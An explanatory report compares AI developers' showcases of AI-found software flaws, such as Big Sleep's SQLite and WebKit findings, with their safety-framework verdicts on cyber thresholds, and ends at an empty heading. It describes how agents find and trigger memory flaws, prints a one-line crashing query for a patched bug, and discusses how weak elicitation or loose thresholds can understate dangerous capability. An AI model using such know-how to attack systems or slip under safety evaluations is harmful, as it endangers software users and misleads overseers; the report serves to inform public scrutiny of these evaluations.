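# AI developers' vulnerability discoveries compared with their own cyber safety verdicts

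## What are the two kinds of statement?

Companies that develop large AI models publish two kinds of statement about how well those models can hack. The first, which this report calls a showcase, is a security team's announcement that an AI has found real, previously unknown flaws in software that people use. The second, which it calls a verdict, is a safety team's conclusion on whether a model has reached a level of hacking ability that the company has defined as dangerous. From 2024 until early 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic published increasingly impressive showcases, while their verdicts remained that no model had reached the dangerous level. In September 2026 OpenAI declared that a model had met its highest threshold, and in October Google wrote that it could no longer rule out having reached its own.

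Google, for example, made both kinds of statement in the autumn of 2025. On 6 October Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, wrote that the company's AI tools had found "new zero-day vulnerabilities in well-tested, widely used software". One of the tools they named was Big Sleep, an AI system that searches programs for flaws. On 3 November Apple released an update for iPhones and iPads, and its *About the security content of iOS 26.1 and iPadOS 26.1* (2025) credited Big Sleep with finding five flaws in WebKit, the software that displays web pages in Safari. That same month, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reported that the new model had crossed an early warning line for cyberattacks but had not reached the danger threshold.

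Both statements can be true, because finding a flaw is only part of what an attacker does. It is harder to determine how large that part is.

### Flaws and how people find them

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone could exploit or trigger to cause harm. This definition is close to the *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many vulnerabilities are ordinary programming mistakes, and those most relevant to this report involve memory. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, quoted in IT Brew (2024), says these flaws concern "how memory can be accessed, written, allocated, or deallocated in unintended ways".

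Suppose a C program reserves memory for ten numbers but accepts an eleventh. The extra number may overwrite whatever is next in memory, which is called a buffer overflow. An outsider who supplies the numbers controls what is written there and, with enough care, can make the program run their own commands. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) cites a buffer overflow in libwebp, a widely used image compression library. An attacker used it as part of a "zero-click" exploit against iPhones, which works without the victim tapping or opening anything. Apple describes the five WebKit flaws in similar terms, saying that three could crash the browser and two could corrupt memory.

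A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, so no fix exists. The term's usage varies, which can mislead readers. Google's threat researchers reserve it for flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of them (reported in Greig 2026, *Google*). In a showcase, it usually has the wider sense of a flaw that nobody had reported, and that quite possibly no attacker had noticed either.

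Once someone reports a flaw, it normally receives a number such as CVE-2025-43433 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that the MITRE corporation maintains with US government sponsorship. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, the finder applies to MITRE or to one of many authorised organisations, including software vendors. The entry must give the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected code, but the expected impact and the route of attack are optional. The organisation that receives the application can reject it, and the vendor can dispute an entry. A CVE number is therefore decent evidence that a flaw exists, but not that anyone could build an attack on it.

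Before language models, the main automated way to find such flaws was fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. An engineer writes a small piece of code, called a fuzz target, that passes the generated data to one function of the program. The engineer gets the target to compile, runs it briefly to catch mistakes in it, and then leaves it running for a long time. If something crashes, the engineer works out whether the fault is in the program or the target. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing project for open-source software, helped maintainers fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities in eight years, according to Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024).

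Fuzzing still misses flaws because it runs only the code that some target reaches, and running a line of code once does not test it under every setting. Google had language models write additional fuzz targets, which found 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that had already undergone hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. One, in the encryption library OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades. The words "well-tested" matter in Kotsovinos and Flynn's sentence because a new flaw in neglected software might show only that nobody had looked.

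### From a flaw to an attack

People often conflate the four steps from a line of bad code to a successful intrusion: finding the flaw, proving that some input triggers it, building a working exploit, and carrying out an attack.

Finding a flaw means recognising that the code can go wrong. It need not include knowing how to make it go wrong. When Big Sleep found its first real vulnerability, in the database engine SQLite in 2024, the human researchers at Google Project Zero (2024), the company's team of vulnerability hunters, admitted that even with the flaw explained it was "not trivial" for them to see how to trigger it. The proof came as a one-line database query that crashed the program. (A fuzzer gets there from the other end. It produces the crash, and somebody then has to work back to the flaw.)

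An attacker usually wants to do more than crash a program. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* page defines an exploit as a tool that "misuses a vulnerability to attack a system". For a memory flaw, this typically means controlling where the stray write lands, then using the damage to read a private file or run a program, for example. Project Zero judged that its SQLite flaw was probably exploitable and published the query that crashed the program, but did not publish an exploit.

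A working exploit is only one part of an attack. According to an overview by the engineers' association IEEE, a vulnerability does no harm on its own; a capable attacker must also have a way to reach it. For its verdict on Gemini 3 Pro, Google's safety team studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and split each into seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and "actions on objectives" (the theft or sabotage the attacker came for). An exploit gets the attacker through the middle phases, but someone still has to choose the target, deliver the exploit, stay inside unnoticed and do the damage. An intrusion that includes all of this is called an end-to-end attack.

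Attackers exploit only a small fraction of software flaws. SC Media reported that nobody had observed attackers using the WebKit flaws, which Apple had by then fixed. Monthly disclosures of vulnerabilities across all software roughly doubled between January and August 2026, to 10,740. Google's threat researchers counted 141 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited in those eight months. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck puts the exploited share higher, at about 1.4 percent.

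Attackers can skip the early steps. The same Google researchers attributed the 2026 rise in exploitation to attackers rapidly weaponizing high-risk flaws, not to a surge in new zero-days. They suggested that AI may be more useful to attackers for analyzing published fixes than for discovering new flaws. So a model could be dangerous without ever finding a new vulnerability, or might find hundreds and add little to what attackers can already do. The full sequence does occur, however. Google has also described the first time it saw an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI produced. The attacker planned to use the exploit on a wide scale.

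### Models and agents

Apple credited Big Sleep, not Gemini, with finding the WebKit flaws. A language model such as Gemini takes in text and produces text. An agent combines a model with a harness, which is the set of tools, prompts and control loop that lets the model act, see the result and try again. In 2024, Big Sleep's harness let the model browse source code and run the program in a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it executes. During the SQLite search, a test input failed because it relied on a missing component. The tools let the model read the error message and search the source code for a substitute, rather than guess at one, before it wrote a new test.

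The importance of the harness was already clear that summer. SC Media reported in June 2024 that no model had come close to passing CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests published by Meta that included finding and exploiting memory flaws. Project Zero responded by building a harness named Naptime, the forerunner of Big Sleep, and improved on the best results for those tests. A poor score may reflect a weak model or a model without the right tools. The effort testers put into getting a model's best performance is called elicitation, and a safety verdict is unreliable if that effort was inadequate.

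Safety teams also build harnesses. Google's testers let Gemini 3 Pro run commands and scripts and search the web. They gave it between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted a single success as a solution. A verdict on a model therefore also depends on how an agent performed, though that agent may not resemble the one in the showcase. Neither Kotsovinos and Flynn nor Apple's credits name the model inside Big Sleep, so those statements do not establish that the system that found the WebKit flaws used the same model as the system in the safety tests.

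### Safety frameworks and what they trigger

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it must do when a model has them. Google published its first in May 2024 and was on its third version by September 2025. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. According to the forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member has published a safety framework, and all of them list advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

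Thresholds are the central part of a framework. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. Thresholds for cyberattacks tend to describe a model that enables an unskilled person to mount a sophisticated attack, or one that can run an attack from start to finish without human help. The Forum adds that nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker. Google's pair of statements is awkward because Big Sleep was doing something very close to this. It was discovering vulnerabilities, and an exploit still has to be built after a vulnerability is found.

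Developers run capability evaluations to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Some are capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises in which the model must retrieve a hidden string. Others place the model in a simulated company network, or compare how well people do at a task with and without its help. A model's uplift is the help it adds beyond what an attacker could manage without it. The Forum concedes that these tests can overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities. Results can be too high because the model may have seen the solution to a public challenge during training, or because a simulated network may contain no defenders. They can be too low if the testers don't use prompts and tools that bring out the model's full abilities, a problem known as weak elicitation.

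At Google, cybersecurity experts review the test results and decide whether a model has reached a CCL, allowing a safety margin for what the tests might have missed. If they cannot exclude that possibility, Google labels the model "cannot rule out" and applies safeguards as though it might have reached one. Google also set an alert threshold to flag that a model may soon reach a CCL, and Gemini 3 Pro had crossed it. Developers generally publish their results and verdicts in a system card or model card, a document that accompanies a model's release. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google wrote a separate report.

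After a positive verdict, the developer may train the model to refuse requests for attack code, run classifiers that screen questions and answers for signs of misuse, and monitor accounts for suspicious patterns. It may release the model to vetted security professionals first and to everyone else later. Frameworks also provide for limits on further development or deployment. Screening makes answers slower and more expensive, and it may block defenders because their questions about a flaw can look exactly like an attacker's. Vetting can shut out small organisations that lack the staff to meet the requirements. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached no CCL and judged it acceptable for release, but kept some cyber safeguards in place because of the alert.

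### Who writes them, and for whom

Showcases come from security engineers and from executives who represent the company. Kotsovinos is Google's vice president for privacy, safety and security, and Flynn is vice president of security at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Their article also introduced a new bug-fixing agent and a reward programme for outside researchers. Three months earlier, Walker (2025) announced in *A summer of security* that Big Sleep had found an SQLite flaw known only to attackers, in time to stop them from using it. Walker is Google's president of global affairs. The piece appeared in the weeks before the security conferences Black Hat and DEF CON and included the number of Google's booth. Google Cloud, which sells computing services to businesses, reported the same discovery on its blog.

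Companies have an incentive in such writing to make their technology look strong and themselves look useful to defenders. This affects which details reach the public, though it does not make the claims false. Outsiders can confirm that the SQLite flaw existed because it has a CVE number, but Google refused to share any details of how its agent had foiled the attackers, as SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reported. Engineers writing for other engineers tend to disclose more. Project Zero's 2024 account includes long extracts from the agent's working, along with the admission that a fuzzer tailored to the target would probably be at least as effective. Yet even candid accounts of this kind describe successes and seldom give the number of searches that found nothing.

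A safety team must give something close to a yes-or-no answer, usually before release, on whether a model is dangerous enough that the company must add safeguards or hold it back. The team writes for the company's decision-makers and for outsiders, including governments, to whom developers have made public safety commitments. Commercial pressure favours a modest estimate of the model's abilities here, whereas in a showcase it favours a high one. But the company also has a reason to be cautious, because it would have to explain its decision if it wrongly cleared a model and an attack followed. Google's testers leaned towards caution in at least one respect, by crediting Gemini 3 Pro with two challenges that it had solved through unintended shortcuts.

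Google's publications in the autumn of 2025 are consistent with a company giving in to both pressures, but also with one honestly measuring two different things. Departments being unaware of each other's work is an unlikely explanation, because Google DeepMind was involved in both kinds of statement. It developed Big Sleep jointly with Project Zero, and its cybersecurity team reviewed the outside testers' findings for the Gemini 3 Pro report. Outsiders can check the discoveries more easily than the safety verdict. Anyone can look up Apple's credits for the WebKit flaws, but the challenges behind the Gemini verdict are private, and Google named neither the firm that helped write them nor the outside testers who examined the model's cyber abilities.

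## What would cross a cyber threshold?

Whether a discovery such as Big Sleep's WebKit flaws casts doubt on a company's safety verdict depends on how the company defined its threshold. Any such discovery is evidence about the verdict if the threshold is an ability to find and exploit unknown flaws. If the threshold is a rise in expected harm, someone must first estimate how much harm the new ability would add. OpenAI defines its thresholds by ability. Google did too in 2024, but had switched to expected harm by September 2025.

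### Google's wording, 2024 to 2026

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had two cyber levels. A model would reach "cyber autonomy" if it was "capable of fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture". (Opportunistic attackers go after whatever targets turn out to be weak.) It would reach "cyber enablement" if it could enable "an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks", such as those that disrupt critical national infrastructure.

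Testers could in principle check whether a model meets either description, for instance by giving amateurs the model and a practice network. Neither description mentions finding new vulnerabilities, although Google said it worried that models would get amateurs past the difficult steps of an attack, which can include finding a flaw. In a footnote, Google defined a model's capabilities to include anything that foreseeable fine-tuning or scaffolding (another word for a harness) could bring out. An ability that Gemini showed only inside an agent such as Big Sleep would therefore still count.

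Version 2 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) redefined both levels in terms of cost. A model would now reach the cyber autonomy level if it could "drastically reduce the cost" of "end-to-end cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture", whether by fully automating them or in some other way. Cyber enablement was renamed "cyber uplift". A model would reach that level by significantly assisting high-impact attacks, such as stealing sensitive data from a well-defended organisation, and so cutting their overall cost by "an order of magnitude or more" relative to an attacker using the AI and other tools of 2024. The definition no longer mentioned amateurs, and Google's explanation now concerned "fairly well-resourced" attackers who might strike more often if each attack cost less.

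Google judged Gemini 3 Pro under version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that September. In this version, Google dropped the autonomy level and the tenfold cost reduction. It kept a single level, for a model that gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, and Google put no figure on "severe scale". These changes may have raised the threshold in some respects, but the new baseline lowers it by counting help that attackers already got from 2024 models. The text alone doesn't show whether the threshold rose or fell overall.

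Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) left the cyber sentence unchanged. It recommended stronger protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It also introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the risks of AI research and misaligned models, but not cyberattacks.

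The alert threshold, which Gemini 3 Pro crossed, had meanwhile become looser. In 2024 Google planned early-warning tests that a model would pass while it was still either three months of fine-tuning or a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the CCL. Effective compute is a measure that combines model size, data, computing power and better algorithms. By version 3.1 Google said the alert was set "marginally earlier" than the CCL and based on a mixture of test results, expert assessments and other information. If a model crosses the alert but remains far from the CCL, Google may move the alert.

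### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version dated 15 April 2025) includes automated vulnerability work in its lower threshold, High. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI lists two ways of doing this: "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened [well-protected] targets" and "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

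To meet that last phrase, the model has to automate the work and exploit flaws as well as discover them, and the flaws have to be useful in a real operation. An agent that reports a crash in an obscure library meets at most some of these conditions. The flaws need not be zero-days, though, so a model that automatically exploited known but unpatched flaws might qualify. The wording also leaves it unclear whether OpenAI would treat automated discovery and exploitation as enough, or would also ask whether they had really removed a bottleneck for attackers.

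A model also reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with tools, it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a broad goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified the safeguards for Critical models.

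OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Such harm is the reason for the thresholds, but testers do not have to show that it would follow. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a parallel document written to satisfy Californian and European law, makes this clearer. Its cyber tiers 2 and 3 reuse most of the wording of High and Critical, but it concerns incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI therefore uses nearly the same descriptions of ability for two standards of harm whose financial losses differ by a factor of at least a hundred.

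OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) describes High differently from the framework. It covers models that can "develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems", or that give attackers real help with elaborate, hard-to-detect intrusions into businesses or industrial sites. The exploit criterion is narrower than the framework's because it requires zero-days that work remotely against good defences. The intrusion criterion is broader because it includes assisting with intrusions, not just automating them. An agent that automatically exploited known flaws in ordinary software could therefore be High under the framework's text but not under the December explanation. The explanation also brought High closer to Critical, which differs mainly in requiring exploits for many critical systems and no human involvement.

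On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it will revise the framework. The announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra against the 2025 conditions, repeating them nearly word for word.

### Which discoveries bear on which threshold

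Discoveries bear most directly on the Critical threshold. A model that builds a working zero-day exploit against a hardened system with no human help has done once what the threshold requires for many systems. OpenAI reasoned this way about Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found and used two zero-days during a test on recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. In expert-led assessments, Astra also linked new flaws into an attack that escaped a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. Another chain gave an ordinary user of a hardened operating system full administrator control. OpenAI concluded from its whole investigation that Astra was Critical. The examples it described involve browser software and an operating system, so extending them to "many" critical systems took some judgement.

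A verdict that a model falls below the High threshold is nearly as easy to contradict, provided that the developer's showcase includes exploitation as well as discovery. The 2024 SQLite flaw would have been evidence only of discovery, because Project Zero published no exploit for it.

Verdicts under Google's 2024 and early 2025 levels are harder to refute with vulnerability discoveries, because those levels concern whole attacks and a model might find many vulnerabilities without being able to carry out an attack. Verdicts under the wording used since September 2025 are even harder to refute, because the discoveries would have to be combined with an argument about how much extra damage attackers would do.

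The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report lists the cyber thresholds of six member companies, and Google's is the only entry that mentions neither vulnerabilities nor exploits. Amazon's threshold covers a model that would let a moderately skilled person discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. One of Meta's is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-maintained software before defenders can patch them. Anthropic's entry includes the discovery of "novel zero-day exploit chains".

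The Forum finds that companies agree on the two dangers already described, in which a model helps non-experts mount sophisticated attacks or carries out a whole attack by itself. They agree less on the details. Several companies require "significant" or "meaningful" help, but the Forum says developers must judge for themselves how much that is. Companies also have no agreed standard for what counts as a well-defended target. Their thresholds mostly concern unskilled attackers and generally leave out the state-backed groups that could do the most damage. No single test is likely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it is unclear which combination of evidence would.

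The Forum also distinguishes capability thresholds, which specify what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which specify how likely or severe the harm may be. It notes that risk thresholds are closer to what people care about, but that developers struggle to apply them reliably because future risks are so uncertain. The Forum lists Google's threshold as a capability threshold, but it reads more like a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, and the same difficulty applies to it.

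### From an ability to the cost of an attack

Google needs a way to estimate potential harm from test results, and its researchers have published one. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is a sharp fall in the cost of attacks. Popa and co-author Flynn also wrote Google's CodeMender announcement, so the company's showcases and safety testing are also linked through individual people.

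The researchers began with 13 highly damaging attacks since 2010, including the Stuxnet sabotage of Iranian nuclear equipment, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. They divided each attack into the seven phases that Google later used for Gemini 3 Pro. Ten offensive security experts at Google then estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google cyber expert of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. Two experts independently estimated each of seven attacks, and one expert estimated each of the other six, with anonymous feedback from a colleague.

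To express all costs in dollars, Rodriguez and colleagues valued labour at a salary of $500,000. They divided the cost of each phase by the cost of the whole attack, and called a phase a bottleneck if its share was at least 10 percent. The averages were as follows.

| Phase | Average share of the attack's cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
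| Weaponization | 35.9% | 9 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | 5 |

Big Sleep's kind of work falls under weaponization as well as exploitation. Attackers usually find a flaw and build the exploit during weaponization, when they prepare their tools, and then use it on the target during exploitation. The researchers' list of tested techniques puts an OpenSSL vulnerability under weaponization and memory exploitation under exploitation. The two phases together average about 46 percent of the cost, but that includes writing malware and other preparation, so finding flaws and building exploits accounts for less than 46 percent. The survey does not report that share separately.

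The next step is to test how much a model can reduce the cost of the expensive phases. Rodriguez and colleagues gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 private challenges from the security company Pattern Labs, allowing at most 30 commands for each, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40 percent on tasks such as evading detection, 30 percent on developing malware and 11 percent on gathering information, but only about 6 percent on exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

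Ideally, they would turn such results into one "cost differential score" for a model, using measures such as how quickly and how reliably it completes a task compared with a person. Instead, they published a coloured chart of potential savings by phase and type of attack, without percentages. Outsiders have the experts' average cost shares but not the share of each phase that AI could take over, so they cannot recompute the result.

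As a hypothetical example, suppose an attack costs 100 units, 15 of which go on finding a flaw and building an exploit. If an AI cuts the cost of that work by 80 percent, it saves 0.8 × 15 = 12 units, making the attack 12 percent cheaper. If an AI reduces the cost of several phases, the total saving is the sum of each phase's share of the cost multiplied by the reduction in that phase.

Version 2 of Google's framework set its uplift level at a tenfold reduction in cost, which in the invented example means going from 100 units to 10. Even free exploits would leave a cost of 85 units. Using the survey's real averages, an attack would still cost about 64 percent of the original if AI made weaponization free. To bring the total down to a tenth, AI would have to eliminate the cost of the five most expensive phases, leaving only installation and command and control. An attack that consisted almost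 entirely of exploit development could become ten times cheaper through better exploits alone. But for a typical attack in the survey, an AI that only found and exploited flaws could not have reached the February 2025 uplift level, however good it was.

Under the later wording, the calculation also requires estimates of how many additional attacks a given saving would cause and how much damage each would do. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that lower costs could increase the number of attacks, but they don't estimate by how much. A 12 percent saving might attract no new attackers, or it might add expected harm "at severe scale" if the attacks were destructive enough. Because these estimates could vary so much, Google can accept that its agents found every flaw in its showcases and still conclude that the model is below the threshold, and anyone outside the company would find that conclusion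 hard to refute.

### When one phase decides who can attack

A good objection to this method is that an average cost can hide a bottleneck in the everyday sense, a step that few people can do. Cost shares measure how much effort a phase takes someone who can do it, not how many people can. The experts in the survey imagined a competent Google employee, who can complete every phase given enough days. An amateur might never be able to build an exploit against a modern browser, even with unlimited time.

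The invented attack shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose 1,000 groups could do the other 85 units of work, but only 20 of them could build the exploit. If an AI then enabled all 1,000 to build it, the attack would take the original 20 groups 12 percent less work, while the number of groups able to carry it out would rise fiftyfold.

Rodriguez and colleagues accept much of the premise, writing that vulnerability research and exploit development have kept complex attacks in the hands of well-resourced groups, and that discovering a zero-day can take months of expert work. They also aim their tests at the expensive phases, so they do not rely on the average alone. But a cutoff of 10 percent of the cost still selects phases by expense, so it would miss a step that is quick for a specialist and impossible for everyone else. Google's 2024 enablement level, which considered an amateur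 attacker, would have caught such a step more easily than the cost-based wording that replaced it.

The objection has limits, because a lack of exploit skills may not be what stops most attackers. They can buy tools or weaponize flaws that are already public. Attackers who gain new exploits may also face other obstacles. If only 30 of the 1,000 groups could stay hidden inside a well-run network, giving every group exploits would raise the number of capable attackers from 20 to at most 30. The objection is therefore strongest for fully patched targets, where attackers have no published flaw to use. OpenAI's Critical threshold, which refers to zero-days and hardened systems, is aimed at roughly these cases.

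The Forum recommends that developers test each obstacle separately, then consider the results together. It suggests asking whether a model does significantly better than other available resources at planning attacks, discovering zero-day exploits, developing complex malware, gaining higher privileges inside a system, and autonomously attacking a hardened target. Under this approach, a showcase would count as evidence about zero-day exploits even without an estimate of average costs, but a list of flaws with no exploits would answer only part of the question about zero-days.

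## What did Big Sleep find in SQLite, and how had Google tested the same model?

Google Project Zero reported that Big Sleep used Gemini 1.5 Pro in the run that found the SQLite vulnerability in 2024. Because Google named the model, this is a good case for comparing a publicized discovery with safety tests. By the time of the discovery, Google DeepMind's safety researchers had already tested the model on a set of hacking exercises, and Project Zero's own engineers had tried it on small programs with planted flaws. Gemini 1.5 Pro is long outdated, and these results are not evidence of what current models can do.

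### From Naptime to Big Sleep

Project Zero had been working since mid-2023 on a harness that would let a language model look for flaws the way a human researcher does. The team called it Naptime because it might one day let them nap while it did their job. *Project Naptime* (Glazunov and Brand, 2024), published in June 2024, describes four tools. A code browser showed the agent the source of any function and every place that referred to it. A Python interpreter did exact calculations and built complicated inputs. A debugger ran the target program, paused it at a chosen line and displayed the values of its variables. A reporter let the agent give up or declare success. If the agent declared success, a separate controller checked whether the program had really crashed.

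The agent also got several independent attempts at each problem. The researchers had hoped a model would weigh several hypotheses within a single attempt, but found this very inefficient.

Glazunov and Brand tried Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, the Meta tests on which models had scored badly. Meta gave each model the full source code of a small program and asked for one input that would break it. The model could not write out any reasoning or run anything. Glazunov and Brand thought this was unrealistically hard, because people who do this work test and revise their guesses. They first repeated Meta's method, then ran the same challenges through Naptime with up to 16 steps per attempt. In the buffer overflow challenges, the model had to make the program print a score that normal use could not produce. In the memory corruption challenges, it had to crash the program. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored as follows,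 where 1.00 means passing every challenge.

| Challenges | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Memory corruption | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Memory corruption, with an easy shortcut removed | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

(The memory corruption figures for Meta's prompt include one improvement. The researchers had added AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't, which makes crashes easier to reproduce.)

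Gemini 1.5 Pro appeared unable to exploit a buffer overflow with Meta's prompt, but it solved nearly all of the challenges with Naptime. On the memory corruption challenges, the tools slightly lowered the model's score on a single attempt. The score improved only because the model could try again and the controller picked out the attempts that worked. Allowing 32 steps instead of 16 raised the score after 20 attempts to 0.76.

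Glazunov and Brand thought that AI tools needed substantial progress before they would make a difference to security researchers' daily work. A test program always contains a bug and always receives its input by the same route. In real software, much of the work is deciding where to look and understanding what an attacker could control.

### The SQLite experiment

By the autumn Naptime had become Big Sleep, and the team wanted to try it on real software. SQLite was a natural choice. Earlier that year Team Atlanta, a group competing in an AI security contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had found a flaw in it, and the Big Sleep team wondered whether their agent could find a more serious one. (Big Sleep's 2025 discovery of an SQLite flaw that attackers already knew about is a separate case.)

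The Big Sleep team used variant analysis, a search for new bugs that resemble one already fixed. Attackers do this by hand, and Google Project Zero repeatedly saw them exploit variants of patched flaws. The method also suits a language model better than an open-ended search does, because it gives the model a starting point.

The researchers collected recent commits, the recorded changes to a program's source code, and removed by hand those that were trivial or affected only documentation. For each remaining commit, they put the developer's message describing the change in the prompt, along with a diff listing the lines added and deleted. They asked the agent to search the current version of SQLite for related problems that nobody had fixed.

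The agent's starting point was a weaker hint than SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed* suggests. The article reported that the team gave the agent a recently patched vulnerability to start from, but the team itself described the inputs only as recent commits. The commit that led to the discovery was a large change to how SQLite handles certain conditions in queries, and the flaw the agent found was only loosely related to it. The team added that human variant analysis often works this way too, since understanding one bug leads a researcher to others.

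### A special value of −1

A database query often selects only rows that meet a condition, such as a price above 10. For each condition, SQLite records the number of the column it applies to, counting from 0. Each row also has an identifying number, the rowid, which is not an ordinary column, so SQLite marks a condition on the rowid with −1. Any code that reads the column number has to handle this value, but the function `seriesBestIndex` did not.

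The function belongs to `generate_series`, a built-in feature that generates a sequence of numbers and presents it as a table. It subtracts 1 from the column number and uses the result as a position in an array of seven memory slots. The rowid's column number is −1, so a condition on the rowid gives −2, and the function writes two slots before the array begins. In the team's tests, this location held half of a pointer, which is a stored memory address. The function overwrote that half with a small counter, and the program then tried to use the damaged address. The team therefore judged the flaw probably exploitable, although what lies next to the array depends on how the program is compiled.

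The agent did not set out to find this. It read the diff and guessed that SQLite might mishandle query conditions in two functions that the commit had changed. It then adapted a test that came with the commit, which failed because the team's copy of SQLite lacked an extension. While searching the source for a replacement, it came across `generate_series` and wrote a query that used it. That query reached one of the functions under suspicion, which in turn led to `seriesBestIndex`, and the program crashed there. The agent had been vague until then about what kind of mistake it was looking for. Only after the crash did it identify the −1 and reduce the test to one line:

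`SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;`

The line selects the numbers from 1 to 10 where the rowid is 1. The agent finished by summarizing the cause, and Google Project Zero considered the summary almost ready to send to SQLite's developers. The team reported the flaw in early October 2024, and the developers fixed it the same day, before it appeared in an official release.

The crash came from a safety check rather than corrupted memory. SQLite's developers had written an assertion, a line that stops the program if an assumption proves false, and this one required the result of the subtraction to be between 0 and 2. Released versions of SQLite leave such checks out, but the Big Sleep team had given the agent a version with them switched on. The agent therefore had a signal that an attacker studying the released program would lack. The human researchers, rather than the agent,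 explained what the same query would do to memory without the check. The flaw is real, but "found an exploitable vulnerability" describes the combined work of the agent and the people who set it up and analysed its output.

### Would fuzzing have found it?

SQLite's developers and Google's OSS-Fuzz project had fuzzed the program for years, so the team investigated why that fuzzing had missed a bug that one short query could trigger. The reason was in large part how the fuzzers were configured. OSS-Fuzz tested a version of SQLite without `generate_series`, and another fuzzing setup contained an older copy of the function that did not have the bug. A third setup could have reached the bug, but hardly anyone seemed to run it.

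The flaw may also have been new. According to a note in SQLite's source code, this function was extended on 22 August 2024, about six weeks before Google's report. The note does not link the change to the bug, but the older, unaffected copy suggests that a fairly recent edit introduced it. If so, fuzzing could not have found the flaw during most of the years it was used on SQLite, because the flaw did not exist yet.

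The team then tried to find the bug with the fuzzer AFL, running it on the same program the agent had used. They made sure that AFL's starting examples included the words `generate_series` and `rowid`, but it had not found the bug after 150 CPU-hours. Adding the key words to AFL's dictionary of SQL terms did not work either. AFL seemed to find the bug quickly only if its starting examples included something very close to the crashing query.

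AFL is guided by coverage, so it favours inputs that run new parts of the code. Coverage is a poor guide to this flaw because an ordinary query can run the faulty lines without triggering it. That is a good reason to think an agent that reads code can find some bugs that a fuzzer will struggle with. But the experiment was not a fair comparison of the two methods. AFL is badly suited to SQL, where most random changes produce a query that the program rejects immediately, and 150 CPU-hours is little compared with the hundreds of thousands of hours that OSS-Fuzz has spent on some projects. Google Project Zero acknowledged that AFL was a poor fit, called its results "highly experimental" and admitted that a tailored fuzzer would probably do at least as well.

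The team also did not publish the agent's side of the comparison, including how many commits it had selected, how many times the agent ran on each, what the runs cost and how many ended in a false report. The phrase "this successful run" implies that others failed. The team also mentioned cases in which the model took a different route to a virtual table, so there was certainly more than one run. The announcement is compatible with one flaw from 20 searches, which would make the agent a useful tool, or one from 20,000, which might amount to expensive guessing.

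### How Google tested its models for danger

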